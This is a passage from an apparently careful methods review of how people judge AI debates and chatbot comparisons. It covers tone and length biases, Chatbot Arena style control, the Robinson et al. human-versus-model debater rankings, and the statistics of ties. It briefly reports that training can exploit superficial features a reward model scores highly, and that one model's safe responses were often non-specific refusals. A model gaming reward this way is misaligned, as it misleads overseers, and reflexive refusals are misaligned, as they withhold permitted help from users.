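Liu and colleagues propose that, before deciding, judges work through a checklist of questions about the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments. They cite the judges' written reasons in support. Among judges who relied mainly on physical evidence, 77% were right, compared with 46% of the rest.

Most of that difference comes from the necklace story, where the thief's high heels had left marks in the bedroom carpet. Looking for physical evidence helps when it points to the culprit, as it did here. Of the 34 judges who relied on it, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the other 16, many of whom focused on the colonel's large pockets. In the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence did worse than the others (12 of 19 right, against 31 of 41). Only three judges cited it in the remaining two stories.

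Relying on physical evidence also didn't protect judges against the devices. Judges who did so sided with the debater using a device 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all judges who gave reasons. Liu and colleagues report that checklists have made courtroom decisions more uniform, but haven't tested whether a checklist makes judges of AI debates more accurate.

### Assertive wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that a confident tone makes errors harder to spot. They instructed several language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, marked the errors in each text, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 texts themselves. The crowdworkers underestimated the number of factual errors, especially when the text was assertive.

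Cautious wording narrowed this gap, but it seems to have changed how readily people reported errors more than how well they spotted them. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks are an imperfect standard.

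Park and colleagues found a similar effect on errors in reasoning. A confident tone lowered the odds that readers would report an error (odds ratio about 0.61), so a reader with a 60% chance of reporting an error in neutral wording would have a 48% chance in confident wording. Tone had no measurable effect on whether people agreed with the conclusion or said they trusted it, so a study that asked only about agreement and trust would have missed the problem.

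Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual participants difficult geography questions with only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and not the answer itself. Participants then chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. When the wording expressed certainty, they relied on the model 65% of the time on average, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. People were also more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English, so teaching models to hedge may help less in some languages than in others.

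To estimate the harm, Rathi and colleagues multiply this reliance by how often a model is wrong when it sounds certain. For GPT-4o in English, that is 66.3% × 11.3%, or about 7.5%. This assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. The experiment never showed participants the answer, so their reliance could not depend on whether it was right, but readers who see a confident and obviously silly answer may not rely on it. The error rate also comes from a different set of questions.

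Sounding more certain doesn't always make an argument more convincing. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 304 people. A moderately confident tone moved people toward the model's position, and an unsure tone pushed people away from it. Definitive statements seemed to discourage some people from changing sides.

One remedy is to put both arguments in the same tone before anyone judges them. These experiments show that tone affects verdicts, but they did not test whether matching it makes verdicts more accurate. Rewriting can also change more than the tone. When Hosking and colleagues told their models to be cautious, the share of requests the models refused rose from 3.5% to 24%.

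### Length and formatting

People who compare chatbot replies tend to prefer the longer one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that picking the longer reply matches 57.1% of human choices in Chatbot Arena, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the longer replies were presumably better, so the preference isn't all bias.

In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, introduced a correction called style control. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, it adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model. If β is the logarithm of a model's strength, the ordinary version sets the log-odds that model A beats model B at β_A − β_B. With length added, this becomes

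log-odds(A beats B) = β_A − β_B + γ × (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B)

where L is the number of tokens in a reply and γ measures how much a difference in length is worth. Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. Replies of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, while replies of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Further terms cover headers, bold text and lists.

The regression can separate length from strength because the same models meet many times with replies of different lengths. Suppose A beats B in 50% of meetings when their replies are equally long and in 60% when A's reply is three times as long. The 50% win rate at equal length means that β_A and β_B are equal. When A's reply is three times as long, the length difference is 0.5 and the log-odds of A winning are 0.405, so γ is 0.405/0.5, or 0.81. If A usually writes three times as much as B, the ordinary ranking will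 put A ahead even though the controlled ranking puts them level.

The correction moved two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Length had a much larger effect than formatting. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a second public ranking that controls for length, formatting and also loading time, which has nothing to do with the text.

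Li and colleagues point out that their analysis is observational. If a model writes more when it has more to say, γ will include the value of the extra content, and the correction will remove credit the model deserved. For example, a reply that explains its reasoning step by step is both longer and better. They said they would run randomized trials to separate the effect of length from that of content.

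In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite replies so that the two in each pair differed mainly in one feature, such as length, lists or jargon. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Across five features, people's choices had a slight negative correlation with the added feature (−0.12), while a reward model's choices had a positive one (0.36).

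In ordinary comparisons, by contrast, the content varies as well. In a sample of data used to train reward models, people chose the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one reply had it, and the reply with a list 65.5% of the time. So some of the apparent preference for such features probably comes from the content of the replies that have them. Lists may be an exception, because reward models strongly favoured them even in the rewritten pairs, and people disagreed with the models in only about 15% of those pairs.

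Researchers have therefore tried matching with human judges, but not to make the judges more accurate. Most of Bharadwaj and colleagues' questions had no gold label to measure accuracy against. A word limit is simpler in debates. Carro and colleagues capped each speech at 100 words but did not compare this with speeches of unequal length. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes how, when developers correct only for length and train on the result, training can exploit other superficial features that the reward model still scores highly.

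### Who people think wrote the argument

The same text can have a different effect depending on who people think wrote it. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that always argued against their initial view. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot, and others believed they were talking to another participant. Those who thought it was a chatbot argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was fixed, so the chatbot group may have seen little point in arguing.

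By contrast, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) report in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* that people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved were more critical of its arguments. Marusich and colleagues also cite three earlier studies in which labels or reminders that a text was AI-generated reduced people's trust in it.

These findings are compatible, because someone can distrust a chatbot and still not bother to argue with it. The topics may matter too. De Wynter and Yuan asked people to choose a topic, preferably one they felt strongly about, whereas few people feel strongly about morning exercise. Tomaino's experiments give clearer evidence that belief about the author matters, because a model wrote the replies under both labels. De Wynter and Yuan collected 51 debates, only 38 of which had a human debater, so a few people could change their results.

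To keep an argument's source from biasing judges, researchers usually hide it. De Wynter and Yuan waited until the scoring was finished to tell the five people who scored their debates that some debaters were models. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), people compared a human-written scientific finding with a machine-written version of it, shown side by side in random order, and did not know that this was the difference. Tomaino's experiments show that a label can change how much people's views shift, so removing it should matter. But they can't show whether people then judge more accurately, because they asked about when to exercise, which has no right answer.

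Hiding the source also doesn't stop people from guessing it, and de Wynter and Yuan's results suggest that merely suspecting a machine wrote an argument is enough to make people more critical. Researchers can ask people afterward who they thought the author was. But in a study of how people treat a chatbot's arguments in everyday use, hiding the source removes part of what researchers are trying to measure, because users normally know a machine wrote them. Showing the same text labeled as human-written and as machine-written lets researchers measure the effects of both the label and the text.

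## Ranking human and machine debaters by pairwise comparison

Researchers can rank human and machine debaters by asking readers which of two arguments is more convincing and collecting enough of these votes to compare the writers. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, ranked 13 people and nine versions of language models this way. They then ranked the same debaters by who had won their debates under a formal rule. The models took the top nine places in the first ranking but not in the second. Robinson and colleagues conclude that sounding persuasive and arguing logically do not always go together.

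### The debates and the two questions

All 192 debates were about the trade-offs of government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK. The human debaters were computer science undergraduates at the University of Liverpool, who did not know whether they faced a person or a model. The models were GPT-4o, Mistral Medium and xAI's Grok 3, each in three versions. The first wrote each reply in one go. The second divided the work among several agents, some of which wrote candidate sentences while another picked the most persuasive. The third also retrieved examples from a database of political arguments. Each debater argued from an assigned left-wing or right-wing position, in turns of up to five sentences. Of the debates, 144 were between two models, 36 between a person and a model, and 12 between two people.

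For the human ranking, raters read two four-turn excerpts from different debates and compared Speaker A in one with Speaker A in the other. Both speakers argued from the same political side. Raters first said which speaker "presented the more persuasive arguments", or that both were equally persuasive. They then rated their confidence in that choice on a five-point scale from "very unsure" to "very confident".

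Twenty-two debaters make 231 pairings. For each pairing, Robinson and colleagues drew six pairs of excerpts, normally three left-wing and three right-wing, and seven people judged each pair. This produced 1,386 excerpt pairs and 9,702 votes from 3,234 British residents with some higher education.

### From 42 votes to a score

Each pairing of debaters therefore received 42 votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25 raters prefer debater A, 11 prefer debater B and 6 call them equal. Robinson and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side, which makes the result 28 to 14. They enter it in a win matrix, where each row shows how often one debater beat each of the others. With a third debater, the matrix might look like this:

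| | beat A | beat B | beat C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 28 | 28 | 56 |
| **B** | 14 | – | 28 | 42 |
| **C** | 14 | 14 | – | 28 |

Taken alone, the first result makes A twice as strong as B. But the Bradley–Terry model gives each debater a single strength, and no set of strengths fits all three results exactly. If A were twice as strong as B, and B twice as strong as C, A would be four times as strong as C and should have won about 34 of the 42 votes between them instead of 28. The best-fitting strengths are 1.60 for A, 1 for B and 0.63 for C. With these strengths, A's predicted share of the votes against B is 61%, although A actually got 67%. A's score therefore depends partly on the votes between B and C.

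Robinson and colleagues then take logarithms and rescale the results so that the weakest debater scores 0 and the strongest 1. In the example, A, B and C would score 1, 0.5 and 0. They would get the same scores if the stronger debater had won each pairing by 22 to 20, or by 40 to 2. The published scores therefore give the debaters' order and the relative size of the gaps between them, but can't be used to work out how often one debater would beat another.

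When every pairing has the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry order is the order of the vote totals (56, 42 and 28 in the example), so the human ranking hardly depends on the model. The formal ranking depends on it much more, because the debaters met different opponents different numbers of times, and how much a win over each opponent should count must be estimated.

### What one strength per debater assumes

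With 22 debaters, the model replaces 231 pairwise probabilities with 21 free numbers. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) attributes the model's inability to represent cycles to this reduction. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that cycles occur when different attributes decide different comparisons. For example, A might beat B because A has better evidence, B might beat C by being clearer, and C might beat A by being funnier.

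Cycles seem to be uncommon when people compare single arguments. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, had five people judge each of 16,927 pairs of arguments from debating websites, about 530 for each of 32 topics. After setting aside ties and unreliable labels, they had to drop an average of 35 of the roughly 400 remaining pairs per topic to remove every cycle. But these were short texts defending the same position, and a debater's performance can vary more.

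The model also assumes that a debater is equally strong whatever the subject, side or opponent. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) finds that the side matters. Robinson and colleagues balanced left-wing and right-wing excerpts for all but one student, who had only argued from the left. They could not balance topics because they used only one. Opponents may matter too, since half of each excerpt is the other speaker's, and a weak opponent gives Speaker A little to answer. With 42 votes on every pairing, the researchers could have checked how well one number per debater predicts the actual votes, but they report no such check.

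### How the two rankings differ

The best student came tenth in the human ranking, behind all nine versions of the three models. If it made no difference whether a debater was a person or a model, the chance of this would be one in 497,420, or one in 560 if each model counted as one debater. Luck is therefore not a plausible explanation. Better human debaters might not have changed the result either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI shifted people's attitudes by 4.6 percentage points more than 56 elite competitive debaters did.

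Under the formal rule, a student came first. Robinson and colleagues write that humans took six of the top ten places, but their table lists only five: first, sixth, seventh, ninth and tenth. Humans took all the bottom eight places. The average place was 8.0 for the models and 13.9 for the students, so the models still did better overall.

| Place in human ranking → place in formal ranking | Base | Several agents | Several agents with retrieval |
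|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 → 4 | 5 → 11 | 1 → 13 |
| Grok 3 | 9 → 12 | 4 → 3 | 2 → 14 |
| Mistral Medium | 8 → 2 | 7 → 8 | 6 → 5 |

The two versions readers liked best fell to 13th and 14th. Robinson and colleagues say that adding agents and retrieval consistently improved the models' standing with readers. Every version with retrieval placed above its base version, but GPT-4o with several agents and no retrieval placed below its base version.

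The paper gives three measures of how far apart the rankings are. The two rankings put 88 of the 231 pairs of debaters in opposite orders, a Kendall distance of 0.381. A debater's place differs between them by 5.5 on average, a footrule distance of 0.504 of the maximum. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated on the places, is 0.410. On average, two random orders would disagree on half the pairs and differ by 7.3 places per debater. About 6% of random orders would agree with the human ranking at least as well as the formal ranking does, so it isn't certain that the two are related.

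The published table also shows which pairings account for the 88 disagreements.

| Pairing | Number of pairings | Ordered differently |
|---|---|---|
| A model and a person | 117 | 27 (23%) |
| Two people | 78 | 39 (50%) |
| Two models | 36 | 22 (61%) |
| All | 231 | 88 (38%) |

Both rankings tend to put models above people. They agree on the order of the students no more often than chance, and on the order of the models slightly less often. This doesn't fit very well with the paper's discussion, according to which models fall sharply under the formal rule while humans "exhibit the opposite pattern". Under the formal rule, the model ranked above the student in 90 of the 117 pairings, down from all 117.

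### Why a stable ranking can come from raters who disagree

Raters of the same pair of excerpts agreed only slightly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.188. If nobody had used the tie option, two raters would have picked the same excerpt about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement would also be about 59% if 72% of people preferred one excerpt in every pair, so an alpha this low is compatible with fairly clear majorities.

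Alpha for the confidence ratings was 0.04. Robinson and colleagues apparently counted "somewhat confident" and "very confident" as full disagreement, which lowers alpha, but the low value also suggests that people's confidence had little to do with which excerpts they were reading. The ranking does not use the confidence ratings.

Subgroups of raters nevertheless produced nearly the same ranking as the whole panel. The women's ranking differed from the overall one on 6 of the 231 pairings, the men's on 11, the left-leaning raters' on 7, and the right-leaning raters' on 25. The ranking by raters over 70 differed most, on 51 pairings, but there were only 58 raters in that group.

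These comparisons overstate agreement because the overall ranking includes each subgroup's own votes, and women cast well over half of the total. The ranking is still stable, because the figures also limit how far two subgroups can differ from each other. If the women's ranking differs from the overall one on 6 pairings and the men's on 11, the two can differ from each other on at most 17. Left-leaning and right-leaning raters can differ on at most 32, or 14%.

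That is possible because each debater's rank is based on 882 votes. If the votes were independent, a debater's share of them would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but the real margin is larger because seven people judged the same excerpts. With that many votes, differences in taste largely cancel out, such as one reader preferring statistics and another anecdotes.

Collecting more votes doesn't remove a preference that all the readers share. Suppose all 22 debaters argue equally well, but 65% of readers of every age, sex and political leaning prefer the more polished of two texts, and the models' texts are always more polished than the students'. Each model would get 65% of the votes against students and 50% against other models, or 59% overall, while each student would get 44% overall. The models would fill the top nine places in every subgroup, and more votes would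 only make the ranking look more certain. If some students also wrote more polished sentences than others, the order among the students would be stable too.

Length could have a similar effect, as could the 30-minute limit the students were typing against. One way to test this is the style control that LMSYS added to its chatbot ranking. Robinson and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could add a term for length to their model and see whether the students move up. The subgroup comparison can't test this, because every subgroup read the same excerpts.

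### What the formal rule rewards

Robinson and colleagues call the second ranking "logical persuasiveness". The rule behind it comes from *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006), which reviews systems that treat a debate as a game with permitted moves. A debater can claim something, ask why, give reasons, ask for the other side's opinion, concede a point or retract one. The first speaker opens with a claim of their own choosing and the second must oppose it. A debater wins if the opponent concedes that debater's opening claim or retracts their own. If neither happens within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person takes part, the debate is a draw.

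This rule does not require arguments to be valid. Participants cannot lose if they repeat a bad argument and never give in, but they can lose immediately by acknowledging a good objection. Prakken calls such systems "pure persuasion" because the outcome depends only on what the participants end up committed to. He contrasts them with systems in which a third party can decide, as when a court convicts a defendant who still claims to be innocent. He also stresses that commitments are public positions, which may differ from what a participant believes.

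How readily a model concedes depends heavily on the position it has to defend. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, models conceded in 4.0% of conversations, but 48% of those concessions came from a single puzzle, which asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its ten-day size. The correct answer is day 9. Models that had to argue for day 5 conceded 54% of the time, so they lost because they rightly gave up a wrong answer. In Robinson and colleagues' debates, a first speaker who opened with a cautious claim would likewise have had an easier time than one who opened with a bold claim.

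The models' instructions may also have affected the results. The prompts ranked conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves, which would have discouraged models from losing this way. But the versions with several agents wrote candidate concessions whenever the rules allowed one, and relied on another agent not to choose them. Those versions could have lost a debate because of an occasional bad choice rather than weak reasoning. The paper doesn't report how often each version conceded.

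Even deciding whether somebody has conceded is difficult. In Prakken's example, Paul claims that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga agrees about the airbag but still denies that the car is safe, so she has conceded a reason but not the claim. In Robinson and colleagues' system, each model judged whether it had made a losing move. GPT-4o classified the students' sentences, including in debates where GPT-4o was the opponent. On a test of 60 sentences, it scored about 0.6 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the six types of move, where 1 is perfect. It mostly confused two types of question, which cannot end a debate, but it still scored only about 0.75 with both types left out. A separate prompt checked whether a concession applied to the opponent's opening claim, and the paper gives no accuracy figure for that step.

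### How much evidence the formal ranking rests on

On average, each model appeared 36 times in the 192 debates, but each student appeared fewer than five times. A student who wins three debates out of five could have a true win rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. Rankings based on so few debates would differ a lot even if they measured the same skill, and this alone could explain why the two rankings agree on the students' order only half the time.

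The comparison between students and models is no more reliable. It rests on the 36 mixed debates, because debates between two models don't show how models compare with people. Robinson and colleagues don't report how many of the mixed debates the students won or how many were draws. They chose only GPT-4o and Grok 3 for the human experiments, and they warn that the base version of Mistral Medium, second in the formal ranking, never debated a person. How it would do against a person had to be inferred from its results against other models.

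The paper argues that both sets of comparisons are large enough because they exceed n ln n, which is about 68 for 22 debaters. It cites Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), whose longer account is *Rank Centrality*, but their result doesn't show that 68 comparisons are enough. They prove that the number of comparisons must grow at least as fast as n log n, since otherwise some items may have no link to the rest. Their guarantee of accurate scores requires faster growth, randomly chosen pairs, results that follow the Bradley–Terry model and a very large number of items. In these debates, three quarters of the comparisons were between models.

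Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is exploratory and that they calculated no confidence intervals. A simple check would be to split the debates at random into two halves and compute a formal ranking from each. If these two rankings differed as much as the formal ranking differs from the human one, the gap between the formal and human rankings would not be evidence that persuasiveness and logic differ.

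### What an independent adjudicator would add

The two rankings are based on different material as well as different standards. Raters saw four turns, often from the middle of a debate, and could not know who gave in later. The formal result depended on the whole debate and sometimes on its last sentence. A fairer test would ask people to judge both logic and persuasiveness from the same texts.

Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, took a similar approach with 1,271 arguments from debating websites. For each pair, they asked separately which argument had the better logical structure and which had the better style, then turned the answers into Bradley–Terry scores. The logic and style scores had a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.81 in earlier work with expert raters. The two may go together because good reasoners also tend to write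 well, or because readers credit well-written arguments with better logic. Both scores also rose with length (correlations of 0.64 and 0.65), although much less among texts of more than 100 words.

An adjudicator who took no part in the debate could apply one standard to everybody, including debaters who never concede, and could decide the debates that ended in a draw. The debaters' own verdicts are a poor substitute. In the debates that de Wynter and Yuan collected, people said they had beaten ordinary ChatGPT 50% of the time, while outside annotators said they had done so 30% of the time. Against a model that followed formal debating rules, the figures were 40% and 44%. These comparisons are rough, because only ten of the debates were against ordinary ChatGPT.

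What the adjudicator has to decide also matters. De Wynter and Yuan's annotators agreed closely on specific questions, such as whether the reasons supported the claim and whether the debater had answered counterarguments (a weighted kappa of 0.86), but much less on who had won (0.41). Prakken describes a more formal option, used by some systems, of checking whether the disputed claim follows from everything the two sides have accepted. That would measure logic more directly than waiting for one side to concede, but someone would first have to translate the debate into formal statements, which could also introduce errors.

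Robinson and colleagues suggest using a separate, neutral model as the judge, but its judgments would first need to be checked against people's. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, gave 12 open-weight models the comparisons that Gienapp and colleagues had collected, and even the best matched the human choices only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49. A model that favors polished text, as readers do, would also tend to reproduce the human ranking, whatever question researchers asked it.

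## What ties and unsure answers record

Robinson and colleagues let raters call two speakers equally persuasive. A rater might choose that option for at least four reasons:

- Both arguments are about equally good.
- Both arguments are bad.
- The rater can't tell which is better, perhaps because the topic is unfamiliar.
- The rater would rather not decide, because deciding takes effort or feels like an endorsement.

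Raters who don't pick a winner may think the two arguments are equally good or both bad, or they may be unable or unwilling to decide. The first two answers are judgments of the arguments, while the other two mostly reflect the rater. Many studies offer a single middle option, so all four are counted together.

### Labels that separate the reasons

*Aya Model* (2024), which describes an open multilingual language model, includes the instructions for annotators who compared model outputs. They were to choose "Both good" if two outputs followed the guidelines about equally well, "Both bad" if neither did, and "Incomprehensible prompt" if they could not work out the task. They were also told to use ties sparingly.

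*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of human and machine evaluators in several languages, offered "Both are equal" as the only alternative to choosing a response. It told annotators to pick the better response when both were good, and to use "equal" when they could not analyse the responses or both were garbage. An "equal" vote is therefore more likely to mean that both responses failed than that they were equally good.

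Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, had people compare 1,500 pairs of model answers with the correct answer in view. Raters could choose "Tie" for equally good answers, or "Both bad / cannot judge" for pairs that were wrong, malformed or impossible to judge reliably. On ordinary questions, they chose "Tie" for 38.0% of pairs and the other label for 11.2%. About half the pairs therefore had no winner, and with a single middle option the researchers would not have known that both answers were satisfactory in most of them. The researchers then counted both labels as half a win for each side. This is reasonable for ranking systems, but the resulting scores don't show whether either system was good.

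Some ties come from the way votes are combined rather than from a vote for a tie. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) counts a comparison as a tie if annotators chose "both good" or "both bad", or if the two models received equal numbers of votes. Ocampo and colleagues asked each language model for its verdict three times and recorded a tie when neither argument won a majority. Under such rules, two people who are certain of opposite answers are recorded the same way as two people who see no difference. Recording individual votes avoids this. A confidence rating also helps, because somebody who is very confident that two arguments are equal has probably compared them.

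Researchers can also avoid ties by adding a second criterion, but this changes what they measure. In the safety comparisons in *Command A* (2025), a report on a model from the company Cohere, a panel of language models chose the safer of two responses, or the higher-quality one if both were equally safe. In a separate test that only checked responses for unsafe content, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than Command A (80.0% against 70.4%), but it won only 26.4% of their direct comparisons. The report attributes this to the second criterion, because many of Claude's safe responses were non-specific refusals.

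### Three ways to count 25 ties

Suppose 100 readers compare arguments A and B. A gets 45 votes, B gets 30, and 25 readers call it a tie.

| Treatment of the ties | A's share | What it assumes about the 25 readers |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 45/75 = 60% | They would split like everyone else |
| Half a vote to each side | 57.5/100 = 57.5% | They would split evenly |
| Count them against A | 45/100 = 45% | None of them would choose A |

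If w is A's share of the decisive votes and t is the share of ties, counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives A a score of ½ + (1 − t)(w − ½). This shrinks A's lead but never reverses it. Counting ties against A can reverse it, as it does here. That rule suits a developer who will replace an existing system only if most people clearly prefer the new one, but it doesn't show which system people like better.

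Ocampo and colleagues entered each tie as two comparisons, one won by each argument. Like the half-vote rule, this splits each tie evenly, but it gives ties twice the weight of other votes. With this method, A would have won 70 of 125 comparisons, or 56%.

Any rule for counting ties that treats the two sides equally will fail to distinguish indifference from disagreement. If 80 readers call a tie and the other 20 split evenly, A's share is 50%. It is also 50% if nobody calls a tie and readers split 50 to 50. In the first case most readers see no difference, while in the second they all see one but disagree about which argument is better. The share alone hides this, so the counts for A, B and ties are worth reporting too.

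The same arithmetic applies to approval. If 45 readers say an answer is correct, 30 say it is incorrect and 25 are unsure, the approval rate would be between 45% and 70% if everyone had to choose. Wen and colleagues count unsure replies as rejections, which gives the bottom of this range. Comparisons are less certain. If 55 readers approve, 30 reject and 15 are unsure after the model is trained further, the new range is 55% to 70%, and the change in approval could be anywhere from a 15-point fall to a 25-point rise. The researcher can't tell whether approval rose or fell without making an assumption about the unsure readers or asking them another question.

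### Adding ties to the Bradley–Terry model

Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model give ties a probability of their own. Rao and Kupper, who published theirs in 1967, assume that a reader perceives the gap between two arguments with some error and calls a tie if the perceived gap falls below a threshold. If s_i and s_j are the strengths of the two arguments and θ sets the threshold,

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + θs_j)

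P(tie) = (θ² − 1)s_i s_j / [(s_i + θs_j)(s_j + θs_i)].

When θ is 1 there are no ties, and the model reduces to the ordinary one. Davidson's version, from 1970, makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j + ν√(s_i s_j))

P(tie) = ν√(s_i s_j) / (s_i + s_j + ν√(s_i s_j)).

Here ν sets how common ties are. Among readers who choose, the odds are s_i to s_j, as in the original model. With only one pair, Davidson's model therefore gives the same relative strength as dropping the ties. If A gets 45 votes, B gets 30, and 25 readers call a tie, A is 1.5 times as strong as B and ν is 0.68. For the same votes, Rao and Kupper's model gives a ratio of only 1.38, with θ at 1.69.

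Both models fit these votes perfectly, so one pair can't show which is better. With these values, both predict that about a quarter of readers will call a tie between two equally strong arguments, but their predictions differ for less even pairs. If 90% of the readers who choose prefer the same argument, Davidson's model predicts that 17% of all readers will call a tie, and Rao and Kupper's predicts 13%.

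In both models, ties are most common between equally strong arguments and become rarer as the gap in strength widens. The basic versions use one tie parameter for all readers and pairs. Because only the ratio of the strengths matters, the models predict as many ties between two excellent arguments as between two terrible ones. They also have no term for a question that makes ties likely whoever answers it.

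### What draws on chatbot comparison sites mean

Visitors to Chatbot Arena can declare a draw instead of picking one of the two replies. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, used these votes to test whether a draw means the models are equally good. They analyzed 106,000 text comparisons, 24,000 of search assistants and 30,000 of models that handle images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws.

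They went through each set in chronological order, predicted a win, loss or draw from the models' current ratings, and then updated the ratings. They predicted a draw when the two expected win probabilities were close enough. They tested four rating systems, first updating after every vote and then ignoring draws in the updates while still trying to predict them. Ignoring draws made the predictions more accurate in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The average relative gain ranged from 0.5% to 3.0% depending on the system. With the Bradley–Terry system, accuracy on the search comparisons rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come simply from using less data.

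Tang and colleagues conclude that draws mostly don't indicate equal ability. Another possibility is that the usual updates give draws too much weight. In Chatbot Arena's version of Bradley–Terry, a draw triggers both a win update and a loss update, which moves the ratings twice as far as a half-win would. Ignoring draws helped least in TrueSkill, a video-game matchmaking system that already allows for draws with a margin much like Rao and Kupper's threshold. Tang and colleagues compared full updates with no updates, so smaller updates might do better than either.

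The other analysis gives more direct evidence about what causes draws. GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If 35% of votes are normally draws, a ratio of 1.37 means about 48%. Prompts in the middle of either scale showed no clear difference, and the most subjective had fewer draws. The gap between the two competing models' ratings had little effect. Even in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps, draws were only 4% to 11% less likely.

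A strong model and a weak one will both name the capital of France correctly, so a voter who calls their replies a draw is right. It would be a mistake to conclude that the models are equally capable. Researchers who rank debaters risk the same mistake, because a tie between two excerpts may be accurate and still be weak evidence of who argues better in general.

### How many judgements a small difference needs

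Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found a stronger link between ties and how evenly matched two models are. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, the median tie rate was 11.4%. It was 21.1% among pairs in which neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes. Tie rates fell as the winning margin grew (a correlation of −0.575).

Lee measures closeness by each pair's head-to-head record, while Tang and colleagues use the difference between overall ratings. The two studies' tie rates also differ widely, which suggests that they counted different votes. Chatbot Arena has recorded "both are bad" separately from ordinary ties, and including those votes would raise the tie rate. It might also weaken the link between ties and closeness, since two models of very different quality can both fail on a hard question.

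Lee's main subject is how many votes a researcher needs to detect a preference. Let δ be the distance between the true preference and an even split, so that δ is 0.10 if 60% of people prefer A. To have a 90% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs about

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

decisive votes. That is 263 votes for a 60% preference, 1,052 for 55% and 6,575 for 52%. With the 42 votes that Robinson and colleagues collected for each pair of debaters, a researcher could reliably detect only a preference of about 75%, although their ranking pooled votes across many pairs. Small margins are fairly common. In 6 of the 34 well-sampled Chatbot Arena pairs, neither model won more than 60% of decisive votes. On BigCodeArena, where people compare computer programs and can run them, this was true of 27 of 66 pairs.

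An inconclusive comparison isn't evidence that two models, or two arguments, are equal. Lee suggests starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes to estimate δ. If 56% of 50 voters in the pilot prefer one side, the full study would need 731 votes. But the pilot's margin of error is about 14 points, so the true preference could be 70%, or there could be no preference. At 70%, the study would need only 66 votes. It may be better to decide in advance the smallest difference that would matter and plan the study to detect it.

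Lee also tests how the treatment of ties changes the number of votes needed. For a pair with a fairly small margin (the 10th percentile), the gap is 13.3 points if ties are dropped, 10.5 if they count as half-votes and 9.3 if they count against one model. Lee reports that these margins require 186, 300 and 385 votes, respectively. The formula above gives lower numbers (149, 239 and 304), but in nearly the same proportions.

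These figures exaggerate how many extra readers a study needs if it counts ties as half-votes. The figure for dropped ties covers only decisive votes, and in the example with 25% ties, a researcher needs about 351 readers to get 263 decisive votes. Half-votes reduce the margin from 10 points to 7.5, for which the formula gives 468 votes. But the formula assumes that every vote is a full win or loss, and half-votes make the results vary less. Correcting for this lowers the number to 351. Dropping ties and splitting them therefore require about the same number of readers, and ties make the study larger in both cases.

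### From chatbot votes to arguments

Votes on chatbots show how often people decline to choose, and how much a ranking depends on how those undecided votes are handled. They are weaker evidence about arguments, because a person who prefers a reply may do so for its argument, or because it is correct, well formatted or agreeable. The voter also usually wrote the prompt and has some idea of what a useful reply would be, while a recruited reader comparing two arguments about school uniforms may have no interest in the topic.

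In Lee's data, more than 99.9% of the combinations of prompt and model pair also had only one vote, so nobody can check whether a second reader would have called the same tie. We therefore can't tell whether a tie means that the two replies were equal or that the voter was undecided.

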